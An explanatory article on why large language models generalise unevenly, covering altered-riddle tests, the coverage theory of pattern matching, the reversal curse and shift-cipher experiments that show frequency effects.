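# Pattern matching and uneven generalisation in large language models

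## The claim and the terms it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They write fluently and solve hard problems, but they also get some easy questions wrong, and users find it hard to predict which ones.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models and 100 people on 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly and the people 50.5%. The researchers then changed a few words in each riddle to remove the trick. The cowboy now leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday. People's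 accuracy rose to 80.5% and the models' fell to 50.7%. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5. All ran without extended thinking, so the figures do not carry over to models that write out a long chain of steps before answering.

One explanation for uneven generalisation is that language models fit patterns in their training text and become unreliable where those patterns stop applying. Stated this loosely, the explanation fits any result, because whether a pattern applied is judged only by whether the model succeeded. To be testable, it must specify in advance where a model will do worse. The claim is that when two tasks have the same logic and are equally difficult for people, but one is common in the training text and the other is rare, a model will do markedly worse on the rare one. The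 claim is also that a model will sometimes fail a rare task that is easier for people than the common ones it passes.

Pattern matching here means answering a new input by substituting parts that behaved identically in the training data. Unlike memorisation, which reproduces a stored item without computing it, pattern matching gives correct answers to new questions, but only within the coverage of the training examples. It falls short of genuine generalisation, which follows the structure of the task and so still succeeds when the wording, content or familiarity changes.

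### What training rewards

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* illustrates the basic training task with an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he… The network should give "deserved" and "expected" high probabilities of coming next and "grapes" a very low one. Its error is measured by the loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half and 3 bits when p is one eighth. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how to adjust each of the network's weights to reduce the loss. This task is called next-token prediction, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Pretraining consists of doing it over an enormous collection of web pages, books and transcripts.

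A pretrained network continues text, so developers train it further to make it an assistant. People pick the best of several candidate replies, and developers train the model on those choices. In reinforcement learning, the model works through thousands of mathematics problems, as The Indian Express describes, and training strengthens the methods that led to right answers. When an automatic check decides which answers count as right, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

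A model trained to predict the next word can learn more than which words follow which. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends this point on the ground that the early *n*-gram models, which predicted each word from counts of the few words before it, are a poor guide to what modern networks can represent. A probabilistic model can still have hierarchical structure inside it, and networks that work in quite different ways can achieve the same low loss.

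The training distribution is the range of material a model was trained on, in pretraining and afterwards, together with how often each kind appeared. An input is in distribution if it resembles that material and out of distribution if it does not. For a model trained on a large part of the public internet, this is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed way to measure how far a given question lies from everything in the training data. This is much of the reason the claim is hard to test.

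### Three things "over-fitted" can mean

People who hold the pattern-matching view often say that language models are over-fitted. In statistics, this means that a model does well on its training examples and markedly worse on new examples from the same source. Large language models mostly do not have this fault, because if training goes through the text once, each passage is new to the network when its loss is computed. The training loss is therefore already close to a test loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe large models as reaching both low training loss and low test loss, which means that they generalise in the statistical sense.

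The gap does open when developers run short of text and repeat it many times. Earlier work reviewed in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as useful as fresh text. Far more repetition than that does harm. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a run of 100 passes over roughly a fortieth of the text that a standard rule would recommend. Loss on held-out text was lowest at pass 16 and rose for the rest of the run. In later training on worked solutions, however, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that many passes over a small set improved the reasoning of Olmo3-7B, a small open model, more than one pass over a larger set did.

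A separate complaint is that a model fits its training distribution, so its error is low on inputs from that distribution, but training doesn't determine how it behaves on others. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, studied a case where the training distribution is fully known. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with one gap and fifteen numbered tiles, which the player slides into order. Bhatia wrote out solutions to a million random boards as strings of tokens, 16 for the starting position and one for each move, and trained a small GPT (the type of network behind ChatGPT) only on these. Given 3,000 new random boards, the model solved 2,996 with exactly the same moves as the algorithm that had produced the training solutions, and solved two of the other four with different moves. Memorisation cannot explain this, since the puzzle has more than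 ten trillion arrangements.

Then Bhatia gave the network a board one move from completion. It made a few moves and lost by trying to shift a tile that could not move. It also lost from a board that was already solved, and it had given its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. Only about one in three million random boards lies within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million would contain, on average, a third of one such board. The network is close to perfect on fresh boards from the same source, so by the statistical test it is not over-fitted, even though it fails on boards that the source almost never produces.

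"Over-fitted" can also describe a model fitted too closely to the evaluations that developers train towards. As The Yale Review points out, benchmark scores help sell models and get papers accepted, so there is steady pressure to improve whatever the benchmarks measure. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's standing on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes, may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. The crudest form is contamination, where the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Over-fitting to evaluations can also happen without leaked questions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that developers design further training with the evaluations in mind.

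A low loss on held-out text answers only the statistical charge. It leaves the other two exactly where they were.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Suppose two learners train on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with 1,000 sums from the interior of the addition table held back for testing. One learner uses the rule for addition, with carrying. The other stores the sums it was trained on and fills each gap by averaging the stored neighbours on either side. If 47 + 38 was held back, the second learner averages 46 + 38 = 84 and 48 + 38 = 86 to get 85. This gives the right answer because sums rise evenly along each row of the table, so both learners score 100% on the test.

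For 472 + 385, the rule gives 857. The storing learner has no entries beyond these numbers. If it returns the nearest entry in such cases, it gives 99 + 99 = 198. If it instead extends the straight line through its outermost entries, it also gives 857. Tests on numbers below 100 cannot distinguish these cases. A learner's answers on longer numbers depend on how it is built.

Reizinger and colleagues make the same argument for language models. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss a model pays for not matching the true probabilities exactly. It breaks up into one term for each possible opening of a text:

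extra loss = Σ (probability of the opening) × (error in predicting what follows it)

An opening that never occurs has probability zero, so how a model would continue it has no effect on the average test loss. Two models can therefore both reach the lowest possible test loss and still continue that opening in different ways. An error on a rare opening has little effect. If the opening occurs once in a million texts and the model's error there is 10 bits, the average rises by 0.00001 bits.

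To see how a trained network continues text that could not have occurred in training, the researchers used strings made of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. These strings follow two rules, that the counts match and that no *a* comes after a *b*. An opening such as *abaa* breaks the second rule, but the network can still continue it so that the counts match. On broken openings of eight letters, the network matched the counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with zero before training. The researchers then trained two more networks, one with extra examples that favoured the counting rule on broken openings and one with extra examples that worked against it. All three networks reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the counting rule on broken openings.

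The loss did not require the 43.7%, which the researchers attribute to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others. A network may apply the right rule well beyond its training data even though the loss does not determine its behaviour there, and the only way to find out is to test it on such inputs.

Models can fail abruptly when researchers test them beyond their training data. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) re-examines a network that others had built to learn small formal languages quickly. The network's published score counted only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, and by that measure it does well on the matched *a*s and *b*s. Past a certain length, though, it no longer predicts where the string should end, so a real network fails in the same way as the storing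 learner.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) adds a case in which every correct probability is known. Small recurrent networks predict the next board in a game. Each board is low, neutral or high; a high board switches a hidden mode on, a low one switches it off, and a neutral one leaves it unchanged. With the mode off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. With it on, the probabilities are ¼, ¼ and ½. In ordinary play the networks' average error was below 0.0003 bits, more than thirty times better than the pass mark. Tsiokos also tested them on constructed sequences, each a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. The largest error there was about 0.25 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities). The two modes are also 0.25 apart, so the worst predictions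 were as far off as if the network had the mode backwards. Eight neutral boards in a row have a probability of 1 in 65,536, so errors on such runs barely affect the average. Rarity does not fully explain the errors, since misreadings also clustered on boards near the cutoffs between categories, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

A shortcut is a cue that usually goes with the right answer but does not determine it. The Yale Review recounts a 2018 finding about a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Test photographs from the same collection follow the same pattern, so the shortcut raises the test score. Detecting it requires examples in which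 the cue and the answer don't match, such as a benign lesion photographed beside a ruler. The form of a riddle may be a similar cue, since questions phrased that way nearly always contain a trick.

### Where "jagged" comes from

The usual word for the unevenness is "jagged". In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces it to a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They ran a field experiment with knowledge workers and described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post about models that solve complex mathematics problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within minutes to point out the earlier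 paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it. The Indian Express quotes Karpathy contrasting the models with people, whose abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood.

Jaggedness is unevenness measured against a human sense of what is hard. The one-move puzzle is the unusual one relative to Bhatia's training boards. As Tsiokos remarks, the term also describes unevenness without explaining it, since researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task needs in a large system, or whether the network computes them.

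A much-cited pair of results has this weakness. Stanford HAI sets Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad beside results from ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the top model scored 50.6% and people scored 90.1%. Stanford HAI does not say that the top clock-reader was the same model, and reading a clock requires vision as well as reasoning. The training distribution may still contribute to the failure. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) notes that clock photographs online tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten. The top ClockBench score has also risen from the 13.3% that The Decoder had earlier reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

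### What the claim predicts and what would count against it

If the claim is right, models should do better on familiar problems than on equally difficult unfamiliar ones. Testing this requires a measure of familiarity that does not come from the failures themselves. Fascendini and colleagues measured it by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models that could recite more of the riddles also solved more of them. The better a model had memorised a particular riddle, the higher its odds of solving that riddle (by a factor of 1.43) and the lower its odds of solving the altered version (by a factor of 0.76). General ability would move both odds in the same direction, so this is fairly strong evidence for the claim in those nine models.

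A wrong answer to an unfamiliar question should also often be the right sort of answer to a familiar one. In the same study, 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Extra training on a kind of question that a model fails should improve its performance on that kind but change little on similar kinds. The rise in clock scores cannot settle this last prediction, because better vision in general would also raise them.

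It would count against the claim if accuracy held steady when testers changed a problem's names, wording and setting but kept its logic. It would also count against it if errors depended on the number of steps in a problem, however rare its content, or if researchers found a procedure inside a network that works for every case of a task, common or rare. The size of the effect also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the smallest drop of the nine models on the altered riddles and answered most of them literally. If later models showed no drop at all, the claim would be false of them for that kind of question.

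Solving a hard problem is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe OpenAI's 166-page proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is technically correct. Nobody had written the proof before, so the model can't have simply memorised it. But the proof could still be a long recombination of familiar techniques, and the claim sets no limit on how difficult such a recombination can be.

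Success on tasks designed to be unfamiliar is stronger evidence than success on familiar ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that come with no instructions. According to The Indian Express, the leading systems could master none of them in the spring of 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and 99% with a new software set-up around the model. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the field, granted that the system builds explicit symbolic models of the puzzles it meets. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only match patterns. For Marcus, the key question is how robust that ability is.

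## How pattern matching generalises and where it stops

Predicting where pattern matching will fail requires knowing which new inputs a set of training examples supports. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines the boundary between supported and unsupported inputs from the training data alone. The definition therefore applies to any learner that relies only on substitution, whatever its size or design.

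Their basic task has two steps. The input is three tokens, x1, x2 and x3, and the answer is

f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

The function f1 turns the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and f2 combines that value with the third token to give the answer. The learner receives the three tokens and the answer but never the intermediate value.

### A worked example

Suppose the three tokens stand for a question such as "What is the job of Mary's mother?", with x1 = Mary, x2 = mother and x3 = job. Then f1 identifies a person and f2 looks up a fact about that person. Mary's mother, Tom's aunt and Paul's boss are all the same woman, Ann. Her name never appears in the training data, and the learner treats every word as an arbitrary symbol. Six cells of the table contain training examples, and the two question marks are test questions.

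| | birthplace | job | instrument | pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's mother | Leeds | nurse | cello | – |
| Tom's aunt | Leeds | nurse | ? | – |
| Paul's boss | – | ? | – | dog |

"Mary's mother" and "Tom's aunt" share two contexts, birthplace and job, and the answers agree in both. As Chang and colleagues define it, two fragments of input are functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

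1. The training data contains both fragments in at least k of the same contexts.
2. In every context they share, the answers are the same.

These two fragments are therefore equivalent for k = 1 and k = 2 but not for k = 3. Any part of the input can be a fragment, and the remaining tokens are its context.

The substitution graph has one point for every possible input, seen or unseen. A line joins two inputs if swapping one k-equivalent fragment for another turns one input into the other. The k-coverage of the training data is the set of all inputs reachable from a training example along these lines. The input "the instrument of Tom's aunt" is one line away from "the instrument of Mary's mother", which is in the training data. The first input lies inside the coverage for k = 1 and k = 2, and the substitution gives the right answer, cello.

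The job of Paul's boss lies outside the coverage. "Paul's boss" occurs only with "pet", and the other two descriptions never do, so the learner has nothing to compare. Yet both steps of this question occurred in training. The example about the dog used the step from Paul's boss to Ann, and two other examples used the step from Ann to nurse. Research on such tasks usually counts a question as in distribution if every step in it occurred somewhere in training. Coverage is a stricter standard because it also requires the final answers to show which descriptions refer to the same person.

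One more example, stating that Tom's aunt has a dog, would change this. "Paul's boss" and "Tom's aunt" would then agree in one shared context, so for k = 1 the learner could infer that Paul's boss is a nurse. It could also reach the cello in two substitutions, replacing Paul's boss with Tom's aunt and then with Mary's mother. But many people have dogs, so one match is weak evidence that two descriptions name the same person. A larger k requires more matches. If there are 50 equally likely answers, two unrelated fragments will agree in a single shared context one time in 50, and in two shared contexts one time in 2,500.

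### What trained networks did

Chang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on tasks like this one. The networks used the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and the main version had 96 million parameters (adjustable weights). The tasks used 50 tokens, and f1 and f2 were tables that assigned a random token to each pair of tokens.

The tables were random to rule out ways of getting the right answer other than substitution. With arithmetic, for instance, a learner that has seen 38 + 47 could get 47 + 38 without substituting anything, because the order of the numbers makes no difference to the sum. In a random table, one entry gives no information about another. The researchers built the training examples from 70% of the entries in each table. They tested the networks on new combinations of those entries, and separately on inputs that needed at least one entry from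 the missing 30%.

Accuracy on inputs that needed a missing entry stayed at about 1 in 50, the level of guessing, even after 50,000 passes over the training data. No learner could do meaningfully better than chance, because the table is random and nothing in the data determines its missing entries. The result is therefore more a check on the set-up than a discovery about neural networks.

The results on new combinations are more informative because the networks could have got these right but often did not. With 5,000 training examples, the coverage for k = 1 already included every test combination, so a learner that relied on a single shared context would have needed no more data. But a network trained on 10,000 examples still got many combinations wrong. The researchers grouped the test inputs by the highest k for which they remained inside the coverage, and accuracy was higher in groups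 with higher k. The network learned the high-k combinations early but improved slowly on the low-k ones, even with very long training. In separate runs with larger training sets, accuracy on new combinations jumped to nearly 100% at around 20,000 examples.

In practice, the edge of coverage is gradual, and a model can fail on an input that is technically covered. Chang and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models do badly with rare combinations in real text, since those combinations share few contexts with anything else. This is a conjecture, because they sampled their own training examples uniformly.

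They also looked at the networks' internal states, the lists of numbers each layer computes as a network processes an input. For inputs a network had learned to handle, fragments with the same hidden value produced similar states. The states for "Mary's mother" and "Tom's aunt" would lie close together, in effect forming a single representation of Ann. These clusters were tighter when more contexts supported an input, and inputs outside the coverage did not cluster.

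A combination can also look new when the training data already contains an equivalent one. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences of string operations, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or picking the most frequent letter. Different sequences sometimes compute the same function. For "banana", keeping the vowels and picking the most frequent letter gives *a* in either order. Networks trained only on final outputs appeared to handle unseen sequences, but mostly when the training data had included an equivalent sequence. When the researchers removed this overlap, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

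This experiment shows how a benchmark that counts every unseen sequence as new can overstate generalisation. It does not test the definition of coverage directly, because the equivalence here holds between whole sequences of operations. Pruthi and colleagues found a related effect in the pretrained model Llama 3 8B. Adding equivalent sequences to its further training improved its predictions of what computer programs would output.

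### How much data full coverage takes

A learner that relies on substitution will get every new combination right only if the training data links all the fragments that share a hidden value. Chang and colleagues proved how many examples this takes. For a two-step task with n tokens, the number of training examples N must be of the order of

N ≈ n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2 and about 2.33 for k = 3, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. With that many examples the coverage almost certainly includes every new combination. For k of 2 or more, they also proved that a noticeably smaller training set will almost certainly fall short on some two-step tasks.

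A rough version of the argument shows where the exponent comes from. There are n² possible pairs (x1, x2) and n hidden values, so about n pairs share each value. There are n³ possible inputs, so the training set contains any particular one with probability p ≈ N/n³. Two pairs share a given context if both inputs are in the training set, which has probability p². There are n contexts, so two pairs share np² of them on average, and the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)^k when np² is small. For n points with random links to join up into one group, each pair of points needs a chance of about 1/n of being linked, again ignoring logarithms. Setting (np²)^k equal to 1/n gives

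p ≈ n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k)

and multiplying by n³ gives the exponent in the theorem.

To measure the exponent in real networks, the researchers varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200. For each number, they looked for the smallest training set that let the network exceed 99% accuracy on new combinations within 100 passes of learning its training examples. The size of this set grew with an exponent of 2.13 for the 68-million-parameter network, 2.26 at 96 million parameters and 2.28 at 1.5 billion, so the exponent was similar even when the network was about 20 times larger. Mamba, which has a different architecture, also gave an exponent within the range the theory allows.

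An exponent of 2.26 means that doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as much data, since 2^2.26 ≈ 4.8. Going from 50 to 200 tokens requires about 23 times as much. Doubling the number of tokens also multiplies the entries in the two tables by 4 and the possible inputs by 8. Pattern matching therefore needs much less data than memorising every input, but the amount it needs grows faster than the number of table entries.

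The theory and the measurement match only loosely. Nobody knows in advance which value of k will describe a network's behaviour, so any exponent between 2 and 2.5 would have agreed with the theorem. The stability across model sizes is better evidence, because it suggests that this kind of generalisation depends mainly on the data.

Longer chains need more data. Adding a third step raised the measured exponent to 2.58, so doubling the number of tokens requires about six times as much data. This figure is purely empirical because the theorem does not cover three-step tasks.

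Chang and colleagues then trained networks to write out the intermediate values before the final answer, a simple form of chain of thought. The three-step exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so each doubling required about 3.4 times the data. Tasks with two, three and five steps now had almost the same exponent. The researchers attribute this to the written values, which turn a long chain into a series of single steps. In the example, the learner would see the name Ann and no longer have to infer from matching answers that Mary's mother and Tom's aunt are the same person. Every training example gave these networks the correct intermediate values, so the result does not show how much deployed models benefit from chains of thought they write themselves.

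### When one input acts by two routes

In the examples so far, the relation between two people matters only for working out who is meant. If the question is instead what Mary calls her mother, or what Tom calls his aunt, the answers are "Mum" and "Auntie", although Mary and Tom are both talking to Ann. The relation now affects both who is meant and what she is called.

Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. Their version of the task is

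f2(f1(x1, x2), x2, x3)

where x2 feeds into the first step and also goes straight into the second. Two pairs with the same hidden value are now interchangeable only if they also have the same x2. "Mary's mother" can stand in for "Jack's mother" if Mary and Jack are siblings, but not for "Tom's aunt".

This leaves each pair with very few substitutes. With 50 tokens, there are 2,500 pairs and 50 hidden values, so each pair in the ordinary two-step task can replace about 49 others. If x2 also has to match, each pair can replace only about one other.

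The networks did much worse on this task. On the ordinary version, their accuracy on new combinations was nearly perfect with about 20,000 or more training examples. On this one, it was still well below that with 50,000, even though only about 61,000 combinations were possible. A network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba showed the same trend.

One network reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes over the data, but its internal states showed no sign of a single representation for each hidden value. The states clustered only when both the hidden value and x2 were the same, as if the network represented Ann as a mother separately from Ann as an aunt.

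More data would not have merged "Mary's mother" and "Tom's aunt". The two fragments really do lead to different answers, so a learner that compares whole fragments is right to keep them apart, and further examples only confirm the difference. To recognise that both refer to Ann, a learner would have to separate the relation's two roles, which substitution cannot do. A score of 96% is therefore weak evidence of which solution a network has found.

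Training the networks to write out the hidden value helped, but accuracy on this task remained imperfect under conditions that gave perfect results on the ordinary task. The internal states also still depended partly on x2. Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may be one reason language models struggle with complex planning, where the same fact can matter at several points. They did not test this on deployed models.

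### The reversal curse

The best-known failure that fits this account is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on two groups of 30 facts about invented celebrities. Facts in the first group began with the name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Facts in the second began with the description, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the name and description in the same order.

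When the question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time and the right description from a name 50.0% of the time. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1% for facts learned description first and 0.0% for facts learned name first. For facts learned name first, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The training data also included other facts in both orders, as a hint that such statements are reversible, but this did not help.

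Models can work out "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts learned in training, not the logic of reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the correct reversal depends on the relation. "Mary's mother is Ann" becomes "Ann's daughter is Mary", because swapping the names would give the false statement "Ann's mother is Mary".

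Chang and colleagues argue that their account predicts the reversal curse. A sentence that runs from a name to a description provides evidence about what follows the name, but it does not show the description behaving like any other fragment that leads to the name, so the model has nothing to substitute. Berglund and colleagues sketched a compatible explanation based on training, in which each adjustment to the network makes the description more likely after the name but does not depend on whether the model will later have to predict the name from the description.

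Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from each of these pairs, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. Berglund and colleagues regard this result as tentative, since they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

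Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that many facts will appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens, because a few facts occur very often and most occur rarely. Their remedy was to train on each text a second time with the word order reversed but names kept intact. According to a survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), all the data-based remedies it covers expose the model to both directions. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy almost equal. The study concludes that the failure comes from learning text left to right, and that the models did understand what an inverse relation is.

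Changing the training task can have a similar effect. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, trained to fill in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, trained to predict the next token.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined why training models to fill gaps helps them reverse facts. They hid parts of each training sentence for the model to restore. On facts about invented celebrities that had appeared in only one order, reverse accuracy was 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, and 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model that reads left to right. Both figures fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that answers the reverse question. So the method works by training the model on the reverse prediction.

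The models appeared to store a fact and its reverse separately. The internal states for the two were far apart, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found no simple linear rule for converting one into the other, though a more complicated rule could exist. In both these models and the networks that represented Ann separately for each relation, correct answers did not require a single underlying representation.

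*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* provides the best evidence that models can answer reversed questions without seeing the reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about who is married to whom. A pretrained model with one billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

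They also proved that such statements can be enough for a very simple one-layer network to answer the reverse question. The proof assumes that the network already represents a relation and its inverse, such as "husband" and "wife", as exact opposites. Given only the forward facts, this network scores every candidate name equally on the reverse question, but adding the identity statements makes the right name score highest. If something similar happens in the billion-parameter model, it is using general knowledge about inverse relations, which goes beyond substituting fragments that behaved alike.

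Newer models still do worse when a question reverses the order in which the source text states a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found this when it tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both orders. It counted a fact as recalled only if a model could answer two wordings of the question in each direction. Without reasoning first, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to recall 25–33% of the facts, although they could supply 95–98% when given the source passage that led up to them. They could therefore answer in both directions for most of the facts, but they may have seen many of those in both orders during training.

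When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, the models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Letting them reason before answering also narrowed the gap. The researchers conclude that the models often have the fact stored but fail to retrieve it when the question doesn't resemble the text they learned it from. For these models, the reversal curse is milder than in the original finding, where the right name was no more likely than a random one. The results still fit the idea that success depends on how closely a question follows the training text.

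### Other routes to a right answer

A model that only matches patterns should fail outside the coverage. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as what happens inside the coverage, so success outside it shows that the model is also doing something else. They name two other mechanisms, in a list they call preliminary.

One way to generalise to unseen cases is to use a general property of a function. For example, order never matters in addition, even for sums the learner has never seen. Another such property is that a certain part of the input never affects the answer. Chang and colleagues also include in this category changes to training that overcome the reversal curse, because a relation and its inverse are connected in every case, not only in the observed ones.

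The other is to reuse one operation in several places. In the two-step experiments, f1 and f2 were different tables, so nothing learned about one could help with the other. In ordinary language, the same fact can be used at different steps. Someone who learns that Ann's mother is Ruth can use that fact in the first step of a question about Ruth's daughter's job, or in the second step of a question about the grandmother of Ann's daughter Mary. Some networks build in this reuse by applying the same weights at every step, and earlier research found that such designs can generalise better on tasks with repeated operations.

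Real tasks usually allow all three mechanisms at once, but the experiments used random tables to isolate one. This limits how far the results apply to chatbots. The networks also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and were not trained on ordinary text. All the inputs within a task had the same length.

Chang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that computes coverage exactly, but its substitution graph needs a point for every possible input. A vocabulary of 50 tokens and inputs of three tokens require 125,000 points, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of ten tokens require about 10^47. Researchers therefore cannot compute the boundary of coverage for a model trained on the internet, and have to estimate it from cruder signs, such as how often a word or a type of problem appears in the training text.

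## Why familiar content is easier than the same task with rare content

If language models get their abilities from predicting text, the frequency of a task in that text should affect their accuracy, even on deterministic tasks such as decoding a cipher or sorting a list. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Embers of Autoregression* and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction, and the embers are the traces it leaves on other tasks. The researchers predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text.

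### Why probability matters when there is only one right answer

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable plain text given the cipher text. By Bayes' rule, this is the plain text that maximises

P(cipher text | plain text) × P(plain text)

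The first factor measures how well a candidate accounts for the cipher text. The second is the candidate's probability as English text, regardless of the cipher text. Only one decoding is possible, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, and the second should make no difference. But a network that has learned the cipher from examples only approximates the first factor, which leaves wrong candidates with some probability.

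One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose the model's knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" over "own" by 100 to 1, but "own" is 10,000 times more likely in that position in English. Multiplied together, these odds favour "own" by 100 to 1, so the model gets the sentence wrong. It would get the sentence right if its knowledge of the cipher favoured "owl" by a million to 1.

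When a task is rare, the model has fewer examples for learning the first factor, so the second influences the answer more. The probability of the input matters in fewer cases. A model has probably seen the enciphered form of "time" more often than that of "emit", but this helps only if it relies on experience with that particular word. The formula describes the problem to be solved, and a system that solves it imperfectly should tend to make this kind of error. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models calculate the two factors.

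### The original experiments

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that shift ciphers are useful here because harder shifts are not always rarer. Larger shifts take more counting, but the most common shifts online are 13 (which forums use to hide spoilers), 3 (which Julius Caesar is said to have used) and 1 (which appears in tutorials).

McCoy and colleagues tested all 25 shifts, telling the model which one to use and showing it an example. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and at least half at a shift of 13. It decoded 2% at a shift of 2 and less than 3% at every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at a shift of 13 and none at the others. If counting were the problem, a shift of 2 would be about as easy as 1 or 3.

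Frequency does not fully explain these results. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers used this web text as a substitute, and it may have a different mix of documents.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other pairs of similar tasks:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
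|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters of words | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort numbers in descending order | 80% |

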